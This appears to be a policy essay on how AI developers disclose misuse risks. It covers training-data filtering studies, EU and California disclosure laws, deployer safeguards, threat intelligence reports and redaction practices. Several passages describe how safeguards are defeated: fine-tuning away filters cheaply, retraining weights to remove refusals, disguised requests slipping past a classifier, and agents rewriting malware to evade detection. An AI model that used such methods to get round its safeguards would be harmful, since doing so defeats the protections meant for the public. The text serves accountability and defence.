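O'Brien and colleagues also found limits to filtering. A filtered model did well when they gave it a passage containing the answer. "Circuit breaking", a post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful topics, prevented this, and the two safeguards worked better together than either did alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The researchers point out that someone who can find the passage with a search tool could also read it themselves, so the model may add little.

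The evidence is also only an indirect measure of the risk of real misuse. Someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46% on the original WMDP-Bio test, so the researchers removed many questions that models could guess. Even the improved test measures factual knowledge, not the ability to do laboratory work. The models handled only text, and the researchers stopped training them once the models passed 50% on the original test.

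Filtering doesn't seem to work for every harm. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text. Some earlier experiments found that removing toxic text left models no safer, or even made them easier to manipulate. A report that refers only to filtering "harmful content" leaves out which harms it means, and this matters because the claim might be well supported for virology but not for harassment.

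One failed experiment shows why developers should report their use of synthetic data. Researchers generated documents full of false biology and trained filtered models on them, hoping to mislead attackers. This often raised the models' test scores. The researchers think the documents familiarised the models with biological concepts, which may have helped the models guess answers.

### Later experiments and the price of reversal

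Deep Ignorance filtered whole documents, but a mostly harmless document may contain two dangerous paragraphs. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show real dangerous capabilities.

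Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did, so a developer probably doesn't have to choose between filtering and refusal training. They also found that even a poor classifier could be effective if they lowered its threshold, accepting more false alarms to catch more of the unwanted text.

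*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one full fine-tuning attack like those in Deep Ignorance costs about $50 in computing, and that an attacker could reverse the filter for less than $100. So filtering can be over ten times more durable than the alternatives and still be cheap to undo.

Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of prose. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral protein sequences and hardly changed their performance on other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. Even the largest recovered fully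 after 12 to 20 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, which cost $47 to $79.

The damage from filtering was also uneven. When the largest model predicted the effects of mutations, the researchers could be confident of a decline in performance for only one virus family, the retroviruses. A reader who knew only that the developer had removed all viral proteins would probably expect the model to be worse at all viruses.

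Attackers also need training data, which may cost more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and expect dangerous material to be harder to assemble. But the proteins in the later experiment came from a public database. Filtering therefore probably protects better against knowledge that is scattered or hard to recognise than against knowledge that somebody has already collected and labelled. A report on a downloadable model should estimate the cost of undoing the filter, including the cost of the data.

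### Developers' accounts of their filters

Filtering is common, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists it among the usual ways to limit dangerous capabilities, but detailed accounts are rare. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading developers had published by August 2025 and found that none said precisely what they had filtered, how they had done it, how much they had removed or how they had tested the result.

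A report from November 2026 has the same gaps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that removed duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit content from the training data, but it doesn't report what share of the data they removed or what their recall was. It also says that future filtering "will include tailored proactive detection for individual harms", which suggests that the filters for Beam weren't designed around particular threats such as weapons or cyberattacks. This is useful information, but readers have to infer it.

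Developers of specialised biology models have been more specific about what they left out. Maiwald and colleagues cite Evo 2, whose developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi), and ESM3-open, whose developers excluded a large set of viral proteins. ESM3-open's developers also showed that the model had become much worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins but only a little worse for other proteins. Readers need to know both what was excluded and the measured effect. Developers can provide this information more easily for a biological database, where every entry has a species label, than for web pages.

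### The EU template and California's AB 2013

Two laws now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. The EU's AI Act has required this for general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the format. California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems available to Californians. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the law requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets that addresses twelve topics.

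| Part of the record | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Large public datasets and most-used websites by name; licensed data by type only | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Collection date | Period of web crawling and latest date of acquisition | Collection period, and whether collection continues |
| Selection rule | General approach, if the developer used only part of a large public dataset | How the datasets serve the system's purpose |
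| Filter | General description of measures against illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose |
| Later additions | All stages of training, with updates | New documentation for new or substantially modified systems |
| Synthetic data | AI models that generated it | Whether the developer used it |

Neither law requires a developer to publish a filter's recall, its precision or an estimate of what it missed.

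The template's section on removing content covers material that is illegal under EU law, particularly child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works. This is relevant to some kinds of misuse, since a model trained on abuse images may be better at producing them. But papers on how viruses spread are legal, so a developer that removed all of them could give the same answer in this section as one that trained on ten copies of each. The template also explicitly excludes "data selection practices", such as choosing data to make a model more capable.

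A developer that licensed a virology publisher's complete archive would tick "yes" and "text" in the section on licensed data, and might mention "scientific text" elsewhere among the general types of content. Small public datasets are almost as hard to identify, because developers have to name one only if it exceeds 3% of all their public data of that type. In the invented example, the hazardous documents made up 0.2% of the collection.

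These gaps follow from the template's purposes. The Commission wants to help copyright holders enforce their rights and help people find out about the use of their personal data. It also hopes to help companies check how diverse the data is, researchers study a model's limits and risks, and competitors and consumers see whether a developer trained on its own users' data. Only the aim of helping researchers comes close to addressing misuse.

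AB 2013 has a similar emphasis. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports that its list includes whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information. The item on cleaning and modification is the most useful for assessing misuse risk, because a developer that filtered out weapons research could report that there. But "we removed low-quality and unsafe content to improve the system" might be enough for a high-level summary, and readers couldn't tell from it whether the filter caught 95% of the hazardous documents or 5%.

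### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argued that the law compelled it to speak, took its property and was unconstitutionally vague.

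On 4 March 2026, federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not yet shown that it was likely to win, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). He decided only that California could enforce the law for now, so AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* overstates the decision when it describes it as the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law. xAI appealed, and on 18 November it asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court to reverse the refusal. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

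The arguments for the law on appeal reflect its emphasis on consumers. California argues that it serves an important interest in transparency to the public, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A supporting brief described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that such laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. If California won, these summaries would continue, but they would still contain little about misuse.

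### What an A+ is worth

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), by researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab and Mozilla, presents a way to grade the EU summaries. The method checks 242 details, such as whether a developer names its web crawlers, and combines them into one grade for transparency and another for usefulness. In January 2026 the researchers found only four documents presented as summaries under the law, none of them from a leading developer, plus a similar document from Microsoft.

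Many more summaries appeared after 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 by 7 August and 80 by early December, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which it could find none. One summary from the French developer Pleias got an A+ for both transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+.

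In August, the lab found that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template requires the main ones. Some descriptions of filtering were too vague to commit the developer to anything. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" certain measures against illegal content, so readers couldn't tell whether it had used them on that model. In its summary for Grok, xAI mentioned no measures against child sexual abuse material in the section meant for them. This omission is relevant to misuse because people use image generators to make such material.

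The grades are weak evidence about most other kinds of misuse, though. The checks follow the template, and only 17 of the 242 concern data processing, the section that covers copyright opt-outs and illegal content. A developer could get an A+ without mentioning virology. Bria AI got an A for usefulness with a summary describing a model trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little disclosure. Low grades don't show that a model is dangerous, either. OpenAI or Anthropic may filter out hazardous biology data very carefully, but their grades wouldn't reflect that.

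### Lawsuits, competitors and a ready-made reading list

Developers have three main reasons for keeping their data secret, and each justifies withholding different things.

Lawsuits are probably developers' most immediate worry. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, and a published list of crawled websites could help the next plaintiff. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of the summaries mentioned data sources that were then the subject of lawsuits over AI training. The risk of lawsuits explains why developers leave out sources, but it is a poor justification to the public, because one purpose of the summaries is to help people enforce their rights. It also has little to do with filters for hazardous material. A developer might fear that a sentence like "we estimate that 100 hazardous documents remain" would come up in court after an attack, but so could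 any honest statement about residual risk.

The competitive argument is stronger. xAI maintains that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page supporting the law, objects that xAI is claiming trade-secret protection for material it got from other people. But a collection can be valuable even if none of its contents are secret, because choosing and weighting them takes skill and money. The Commission accepts this and doesn't require developers to publish the exact mix of their data. The argument is weaker for filters against misuse, because a rival that copied one would mainly end up with a safer model. O'Brien and colleagues published the code for theirs.

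They did not publish the documents that their filter removed, and withholding them protects the public. A collection of everything a good filter rejects would give attackers a reading list, and could serve as training data to restore the knowledge that the filter kept out of the model. A detailed account of which subjects the filter misses could also show attackers what the model still knows. Publishing broad categories is much less risky, since an attacker learns nothing new from a label like "viruses that infect animals".

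None of this prevents a developer from publishing how well its filter worked. For the invented filter, a few sentences would do:

"We removed 1% of our documents to exclude research on making viruses more dangerous. We estimate that the filter caught 95% of the hazardous documents and missed about 100, and that four in five of the documents it removed were harmless. We applied the same filter to later training data and to synthetic text. The finished model scored no better than chance on our virology test, but it did well when we gave it the relevant papers."

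## Guidance for deployers and updates after release

Filtering the training data affects every copy of a model, but most other safeguards run on servers that don't always belong to the developer. A deployer that builds a product on the model therefore gets all of its dangerous capabilities but only some of its protections. The developer should tell the deployer which protections are still in place and which ones the deployer must add.

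### One model through three channels

Suppose a small company sells businesses an assistant that drafts e-mails. The assistant uses a general-purpose model that people can also download or use through the developer's own app. A member of the ransom gang who wants e-mails that appear to come from a hospital's IT department can try the assistant, the app and the downloaded model.

In the app, the developer controls all the safeguards. The model refuses some requests, a classifier checks the others, and the developer can see an account's history and close the account.

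If the gang member uses the e-mail assistant instead, the requests still pass through the developer's programming interface, but they are mixed with requests from the company's other customers. Suppose the gang member sends 50 requests in a day, 40 of them for fraudulent e-mails, and the developer's classifier again detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In the app, it would flag 38 of the 50, or 76%, and anyone who looked at the account would see a problem. Through the assistant, the 50 requests are among 100,000 from the same company. The classifier flags the same 38 and about 100 harmless ones, so the share of the company's requests that is flagged rises from 0.10% to 0.14%.

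The developer probably wouldn't notice. Even if it did, it could cut off the company and all its customers, but not the gang member alone. The company can cut off just the gang member if it keeps logs for each user. It can also attach a user's code to each of that user's requests, so that the developer sees 38 flags from one person.

If the company downloads the weights and runs the model itself, the developer receives no requests, so the company has to supply the classifier, the logs and the reviewers. The gang can also download the weights itself and retrain the model until it stops refusing. For models with downloadable weights, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers keep a way to hear about misuse and work with hosting platforms against versions distributed for harmful purposes.

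| Safeguard | Developer's app | Programming interface | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering and refusal training | Active | Active, but a customer's fine-tuning can weaken them | Active until someone retrains the model |
| Classifiers | Developer runs them | Developer may run them; deployer can add its own | Only if the deployer runs its own |
| Monitoring of individual users | Developer | Deployer, or both if the deployer passes on user codes | Deployer; nobody on a private computer |
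| Closing accounts | Developer closes the user's account | Deployer closes the user's account; developer can cut off the deployer | Deployer, within its own product only |
| Withdrawing the model | Developer can do so | Developer can do so | Nobody can recall the copies |

Guidance for deployers does not prevent misuse when the deployer is the attacker. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes a fake dating agency, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its staff wrote messages with ChatGPT, and it used OpenAI's API to automate some of the conversations. OpenAI banned one API customer and a group of ChatGPT accounts.

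Honest deployers can have their access stolen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes intruders who stole customers' API keys, the codes that identify a paying account, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another case, a lone political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. Vetting customers does little to stop someone who has stolen their keys, so guidance should tell deployers to protect the keys as carefully as the passwords to their main systems.

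### What the guidance should contain

The institute recommends that developers share the steps deployers should take, but doesn't list those steps. The table shows six things a deployer needs to know, with invented wording for the e-mail company. The last column gives the closest item in Annex XII of the EU's AI Act, which lists the minimum information developers must give companies building on their models.

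| Subject | Example | Closest item in Annex XII |
|---|---|---|
| Tested uses | "We tested drafting and summarising in English and Spanish. We did not test automatic sending." | Intended tasks, and the kinds of system the model can be part of |
| Prohibited uses | "Don't let users write as a named person or organisation without proof of permission." | Acceptable use policies |
| Safeguards to run | "Our classifier doesn't cover fine-tuned versions. Run your own on every draft." | None |
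| Fine-tuning and tools | "After fine-tuning on 1,000 sales e-mails, the model refused 71% of phishing requests, down from 96%." | How the model interacts with outside hardware and software |
| Monitoring | "Send a code for each user, keep logs for 90 days, and check accounts we flag within a day." | None |
| Contact | "Report misuse to this address. A person will answer within 24 hours." | None |

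Many uses are neither tested nor prohibited. A company can offer the assistant in Polish without breaking any rule, for example, but the developer's refusal rates may not apply in that language, so the company should test the model in Polish first.

Adding tools to a model can affect misuse risk more than fine-tuning it. In the earlier ransom example, most of the increase in expected attacks came from the number of attempts. If the assistant only drafts e-mails, the gang still has to find the addresses and send the messages. If the deployer adds a tool that looks up a hospital's staff and writes to all of them, it removes much of that work without changing the model. The developer can't test every combination of model and tools before release, but it can report tests with a few common tools and tell deployers to repeat the misuse tests on the finished product.

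Developers should provide more than a contact e-mail address. The institute also recommends a published policy on how outsiders should report flaws and how the developer will respond, rewards for people who find flaws, and a promise not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they follow the policy in good faith. Without that promise, a deployer's security team might hesitate to test the model's refusals, because the developer's classifier would flag the tests as misuse.

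### Annex XII and two kinds of model

Under the AI Act, the e-mail company is a "downstream provider", not a "deployer", because it builds the model into its own system. A deployer is an organisation that uses such a system, according to the definitions on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* page. A hospital that bought the assistant would be a deployer.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must give downstream providers enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations and to meet those providers' own duties under the Act. The Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents, which include the model's release date, distribution methods, licence, size, input formats, and the type and origin of its training data. The list doesn't mention misuse tests, safeguards or monitoring. A downstream provider could argue that it can't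 understand a model's limitations without knowing how often the model's refusals fail, but the developer could reply that it has supplied everything on the list.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers that sign the EU's voluntary code keep their documentation current, store it for at least ten years, and normally answer downstream providers within 14 days. The contact details they must publish are for requesting documents, not for reporting misuse. The code only recommends making the documentation public, so the e-mail company might receive information that its customers never see.

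Two gaps in the law affect the models that need guidance most. Steptoe (2024) notes that the duty to inform downstream providers doesn't apply to models under a free and open-source licence unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. People can download these models, so their deployers have the most safeguards to add. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that modifies a model becomes its legal provider only in some cases. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used for the original model, and undoing a model's safeguards takes far less.

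In the same week of August 2025, OpenAI published documents for GPT-5, a closed model, and for two open-weight models, and both went further than Annex XII on misuse. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI introduced a code that developers could attach to requests to tell their users apart. It warned that it might withdraw access from developers who kept sending dangerous biology requests and declined to use the code.

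OpenAI could not enforce anything of this kind for the gpt-oss models, because anyone can download them. In the model card, it warned that businesses might need extra safeguards to match those in OpenAI's own products, and advised them not to show users the models' unfiltered reasoning. OpenAI had also fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and reported that the model still did not reach the High level in its safety framework. That result is useful for judging what a determined attacker could do, but a company that wanted to fine-tune gpt-oss on its own sales e-mails would still have to measure how much this weakened the model's refusals.

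### When a release report goes out of date

A report written for a release describes the model and its safeguards at that time, but either can change within days, as the filters around Claude Opus 5.5 did. The institute advises developers to update their risk estimates when society becomes more or less vulnerable to a harm, which can happen without any change to the product.

Updating the report with each major version is therefore too seldom. A developer should also state in advance what would make it revise the report between versions, for the same reason that it should set rule-out conditions before a test. For example, it might write:

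"We will revise this report within 14 days if a new test puts the model above a threshold it was below at release, if someone finds a way past our safeguards that we can't block within a week, or if we confirm misuse that fits none of our threat profiles. We will write to every deployer we know of and keep the old versions of the report online."

Outsiders can find new capabilities in a model by learning to use it better, so a model that scores just under a threshold in March may score well over it by August. Failed safeguards matter most to the deployers who rely on them. If a developer's classifier turns out to miss requests in Polish, an e-mail company that relies on it needs to know before launching in Poland.

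Misuse found after release can show that the developer's assumptions about attackers were wrong. Anthropic reports that lone hackers sustained campaigns against many victims, which would have taken several skilled people a year earlier. It no longer treats an attack's sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind it. A transparency report would need revising if its threat profiles assumed that only well-funded groups could attack dozens of organisations at once. Anthropic also strengthened its safeguards after each case, so the report's description of them would need updating too.

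The institute's 2025 draft is weak on corrections. In it, the institute suggests that developers record errors they find in their own disclosures about misuse risk, but marks that record "for internal use". A developer could follow this practice and still leave a known error in its public report until the next major version.

A revised report can help deployers even though it can't change the copies of a model they have already downloaded. They can add a classifier or remove a tool, but only if they hear about the problem. Some will have downloaded the model without leaving contact details, which is a good reason to also post revisions on the page where people download the weights.

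### What threat intelligence reports contain

Developers learn about much of this misuse from their own investigations, and publish some of the results in threat intelligence reports. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers.

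A typical case study identifies the attackers as far as possible, explains what they used the model for and lists technical traces that other defenders can search for. One describes a group whose activity matched public reporting on a Russian espionage operation. The group planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it escaped detection. The speed of this rewriting matters most to defenders, because a new detection rule may now work only briefly.

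Anthropic also tries to assess uplift in these cases by looking at the speed, scale and depth of the attacks. "Uplift" has a much looser meaning here than in a randomised trial, because nobody observed the same group attacking the same targets without AI. The estimate therefore depends on the investigators' judgement of what the group could have done without it.

OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, covers two propaganda campaigns. Operators in Russia appear to have controlled a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The other campaign, apparently run from Iran, used seven invented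 journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6. A 1 means the activity stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading further. Few campaigns rate above 2, but the Russian one got a 5 and the Iranian one a 4 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). One of the Russian group's fake recordings, about an imminent water shut-off in La Paz, prompted a denial from the Bolivian government.

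The rating of 5 applies to the whole campaign, though readers could easily take it as a measure of the danger from ChatGPT. The research centre's staff wrote much of the campaign's material. OpenAI's assessment, quoted by Antoniuk, was that the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

A case from OpenAI's February report shows how a safeguard can work without preventing the harm. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The refusal would count as a success in any test of safeguards. Developers rarely learn what happens after a refusal, because attackers don't usually reveal what they did next.

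Case studies can also be wrong, so threat reports need revising too. For the dating scam, OpenAI judged impact mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. They seemed to be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this, and scammers may exaggerate to their bosses. In October 2024, OpenAI rated another propaganda operation a 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Outside researchers, including the French agency VIGINUM, later found that the partnerships were probably fictional, and OpenAI acknowledged this.

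### Why 832 banned accounts don't give a rate

A well-documented case shows that a kind of misuse is possible and how it got past the safeguards, but not how common it is. Anthropic states that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A developer that publishes ten cases may have more misuse than one that publishes two, or it may just have more investigators.

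The number of accounts a company bans does not show how much misuse occurred. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If it caught 80% of the accounts misusing its models in this way, there were 1,040 in total, but if it caught 20%, there were 4,160. To turn either number into a rate, a reader would also need the total number of accounts. If bans doubled the following year, the cause could be more misuse, better detection or more users.

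Percentages within the group can also mislead. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of the 832 accounts used AI to write malware, or about 560, leaving 272 others. Suppose Anthropic's systems caught 80% of the accounts writing malware but only 20% of the others. The full totals would then be 700 malware accounts and 1,360 others, so the true share writing malware would be 34%, about half the published figure.

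A lack of reported cases is just as hard to interpret. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic says the models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks, which may well explain the lack of cases. But attackers might also have had less access to those models, or used them in ways nobody detected.

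Reports would be easier to compare over time if they came out on a fixed schedule and used the same methods each time, as Allison-Hope and Wallace recommend for AI disclosures in general. Anthropic's earlier threat reports appeared in March, August and November 2025, and the latest came ten months after the November report.

For common kinds of misuse, a developer could estimate a rate by random sampling. If reviewers read 100,000 randomly chosen conversations and found 50 attempted scams, the estimated rate would be about 1 in 2,000, with a 95% interval from roughly 36 to 64 per 100,000. The method would reduce users' privacy somewhat and wouldn't work for very rare misuse, such as serious weapons work. It would also miss scams that the reviewers didn't recognise, because a good fraudulent e-mail looks much like an ordinary one.

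## What may be withheld and who can check it

A developer may have good reasons not to publish everything it knows about how people could misuse its model. It might withhold a prompt that defeats its filters, the questions in a virology test or the details of how its testers worked. But if it explains every gap with "for security reasons", readers can't tell whether the secrecy protects the public or the company. It helps to ask what harm publication would cause and whether a less specific statement could still give readers the information they need.

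### Hazards, safeguards, test questions and trade secrets

An information hazard is true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. Suppose testers find that a model can correct the mistake that most often ruins beginners' attempts to grow a certain virus. If the developer described the mistake and the correction in its report, beginners could fix the mistake without the model. The developer could instead write that the model solved seven of ten practical problems that had stopped novices in an earlier trial, and that specialists thought three of the solutions would save weeks of work. Readers would then know roughly how much help the model gives without receiving any of that help.

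Developers may not recognise which details are hazardous. As the U.S. AI Safety Institute points out, information about some chemical and biological risks may be closely guarded, and developers may have no access to the experts who hold it. A developer could therefore publish a dangerous detail by accident, or withhold information that is already in textbooks. Government agencies can study such risks in classified settings, so a developer in doubt should probably consult one before publishing.

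Details that would weaken a safeguard if published are often dangerous only for a while. If a classifier misses requests phrased in a certain way, anyone who reads about the phrasing can use it until the developer fixes the classifier. After the fix, the description does much less harm, and other companies can use it to check their own classifiers. A developer that withholds such a detail should therefore give a date when it will reconsider. It has little reason to hide that it runs a classifier or which harms the classifier covers, because attackers can find that out by testing the system.

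Publishing a test's questions can make its results unreliable. Suppose a model can really answer half of a 200-question test, but has memorised the answers to 40 questions that leaked into its training data. Its expected score is (40 + 0.5 × 160) / 200 = 60%, instead of 50%. An inflated score helps the company on an ordinary benchmark, but on a test of dangerous capabilities it makes the model look more dangerous than it is, and makes it harder for the developer to show that a capability is absent. The score can also be too low if the developer trains the model to refuse those particular questions. Readers can still learn a lot from a list of topics and a few sample questions, and the developer can publish the remaining questions when it retires the test, unless the questions themselves are hazardous.

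Most of the harm from publishing trade secrets falls on the company. A rival that read exactly how testers got the best performance out of a model might build a better product. But readers mainly need to know how hard the testers tried, and the company could tell them that without revealing their methods by writing, for example, "four specialists spent six weeks on this, with ten times the computing budget of a typical customer."

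Of the four reasons for withholding information, trade secrecy deserves the most suspicion, because a company can use it to hide an embarrassing result. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. A company could also misuse the other three reasons this way, and readers can't detect this from the public text alone.

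### A ladder of disclosure

A developer can publish a finding in full, leave it out, or choose something in between. Suppose a red team discovers that one way of disguising harmful biology requests gets 30 out of 100 past the classifier. The table shows four ways to report this, from most open to most restricted.

| Level | What the developer publishes | What readers must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
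| Full publication | The disguise, all 100 requests and the model's answers | Very little, since others can repeat the test |
| Summary | "One disguise got 30 of 100 harmful requests past our classifier. Two of the answers would have seriously helped a trained biologist." | The count and the judgement of severity |
| Marked redaction | "The disguise was [removed because it would weaken a safeguard; we will review this on 1 March]." | That the stated reason is the real one |
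| Reviewer access with an attestation | "An outside reviewer saw all the requests and answers. She agrees with the count but considers five answers serious, not two." | The reviewer's competence and independence |

A developer can disclose the same finding at several levels. Here it could publish the summary, the redaction and the reviewer's statement together, and the disguise later, once the fix had proved reliable.

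Leaving the finding out without marking the omission is worse than any of these. A reader who sees no mention of disguised requests can't tell whether the red team never tried them or tried them and failed. Marking each removal with its reason also lets readers judge the pattern. They should be more wary of a report with 40 commercial redactions and two for safety than of one with the reverse.

Marking redactions has limits, because describing what was removed can reveal it. METR had this problem with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. Some of the material that Anthropic had asked it to remove was hard to describe without revealing it. METR addressed this with a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

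### What an attestation should contain

When a developer redacts a report, readers have to trust that the hidden text supports the public conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues propose the STREAM standard to reduce that reliance on the developer. Under STREAM, the developer omits the sensitive details, gives them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's attestation in the model report. The standard marks the criteria most likely to involve hazardous details, but developers may also use attestations for other criteria if they reasonably believe publication would be against the public interest.

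That condition fits the first three reasons for secrecy better than it fits trade secrets, because it isn't obvious that the public is better off not knowing a detail that protects only a company's profits. Still, letting a reviewer see commercially sensitive details seems better than letting nobody outside the company see them.

An attestation is useful only if readers can tell what the reviewer did. "An independent expert reviewed our evaluation" could describe someone who spent an hour with the summary and disagreed with it. For the invented 200-question laboratory test on which the model scored 62%, a better statement might be:

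"We read all 200 questions, the answer key and 50 of the model's answers, which we chose at random. The questions do test troubleshooting, but about a third are easier than the problems we meet in our own laboratories. We would have marked four of the 50 answers differently. We did not see earlier runs of the test. The company paid us a fixed fee. It could remove hazardous details from this statement but could not change our conclusions, and it removed nothing."

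Four disputed marks in 50 is 8%. If 8% of all the answers were in dispute and every error went in the same direction, the score could be as low as 54% or as high as 70%. The experts averaged 60%, so a reader would learn that the marking alone could put the model above or below them. The question about earlier runs also matters, because a company might run a test several times and show the reviewer only one run.

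An attestation requires readers to trust the reviewer instead of the developer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that if evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can hardly tell whether they investigated well, and companies can get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers have to trust their honesty but not their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence would also let other companies copy practices that work.

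Cotra's argument is about losing control of AI systems, so it needs some adjustment for misuse. Evidence that a model can help with a weapon may consist of the help itself, which nobody should publish. But evidence about how many requests a filter missed, how reviewers handled alerts or how often graders disagreed is seldom hazardous in the same way. An attestation is a reasonable substitute for publishing the model's answers, but it doesn't justify leaving out those numbers. Even Cotra's own organisation, METR, falls short of its ideal. When it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

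### Anthropic's report of August 2026

Anthropic's periodic risk reports are an example of this. In an earlier edition, Anthropic wrote that it expected to publish one every three to six months and that the reports would go beyond the analysis in its system cards. The edition of 14 August 2026 described the risks as of 15 July.

In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic redacted text if it expected publication to increase misuse risk directly, or if the text would reveal business secrets with too little benefit to the public. METR and an internal stress-testing team could read all the redacted text, and Anthropic asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

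These rules are sensible. The first covers information hazards and probably safeguard details, and the second requires the company to weigh its own interest against the public's. But Anthropic does the weighing and has a stake in the result, so the most important part of the arrangement is that an outsider reads the removed text. For the August 2026 report, METR again received a private version, and the public got a redacted one.

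The August report's three subjects are AI systems that act harmfully on their own, the automation of AI research, and the production of biological and chemical weapons. Only the last is about misuse. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of its core threat models. He understands the argument that they might not be catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks the company has to deal with them in practice. The omission limits what readers can learn about misuse from the report, since Anthropic's own threat reports contain many cases of hacking.

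Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic had changed its threshold for new biological weapons, which now depends only on whether a model could substitute for scarce human experts. He considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes. Readers need no secret information to check a change like this. They can compare the public documents and ask whether a model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one.

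More surprisingly, the report disclosed a failed safeguard. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 133 million exchanges with contractors, roughly 400,000 a day, took place over eleven months without those filters. The number shows readers how large the gap was and probably gives attackers little help, so it is a good example of an embarrassing fact that a developer can publish safely.

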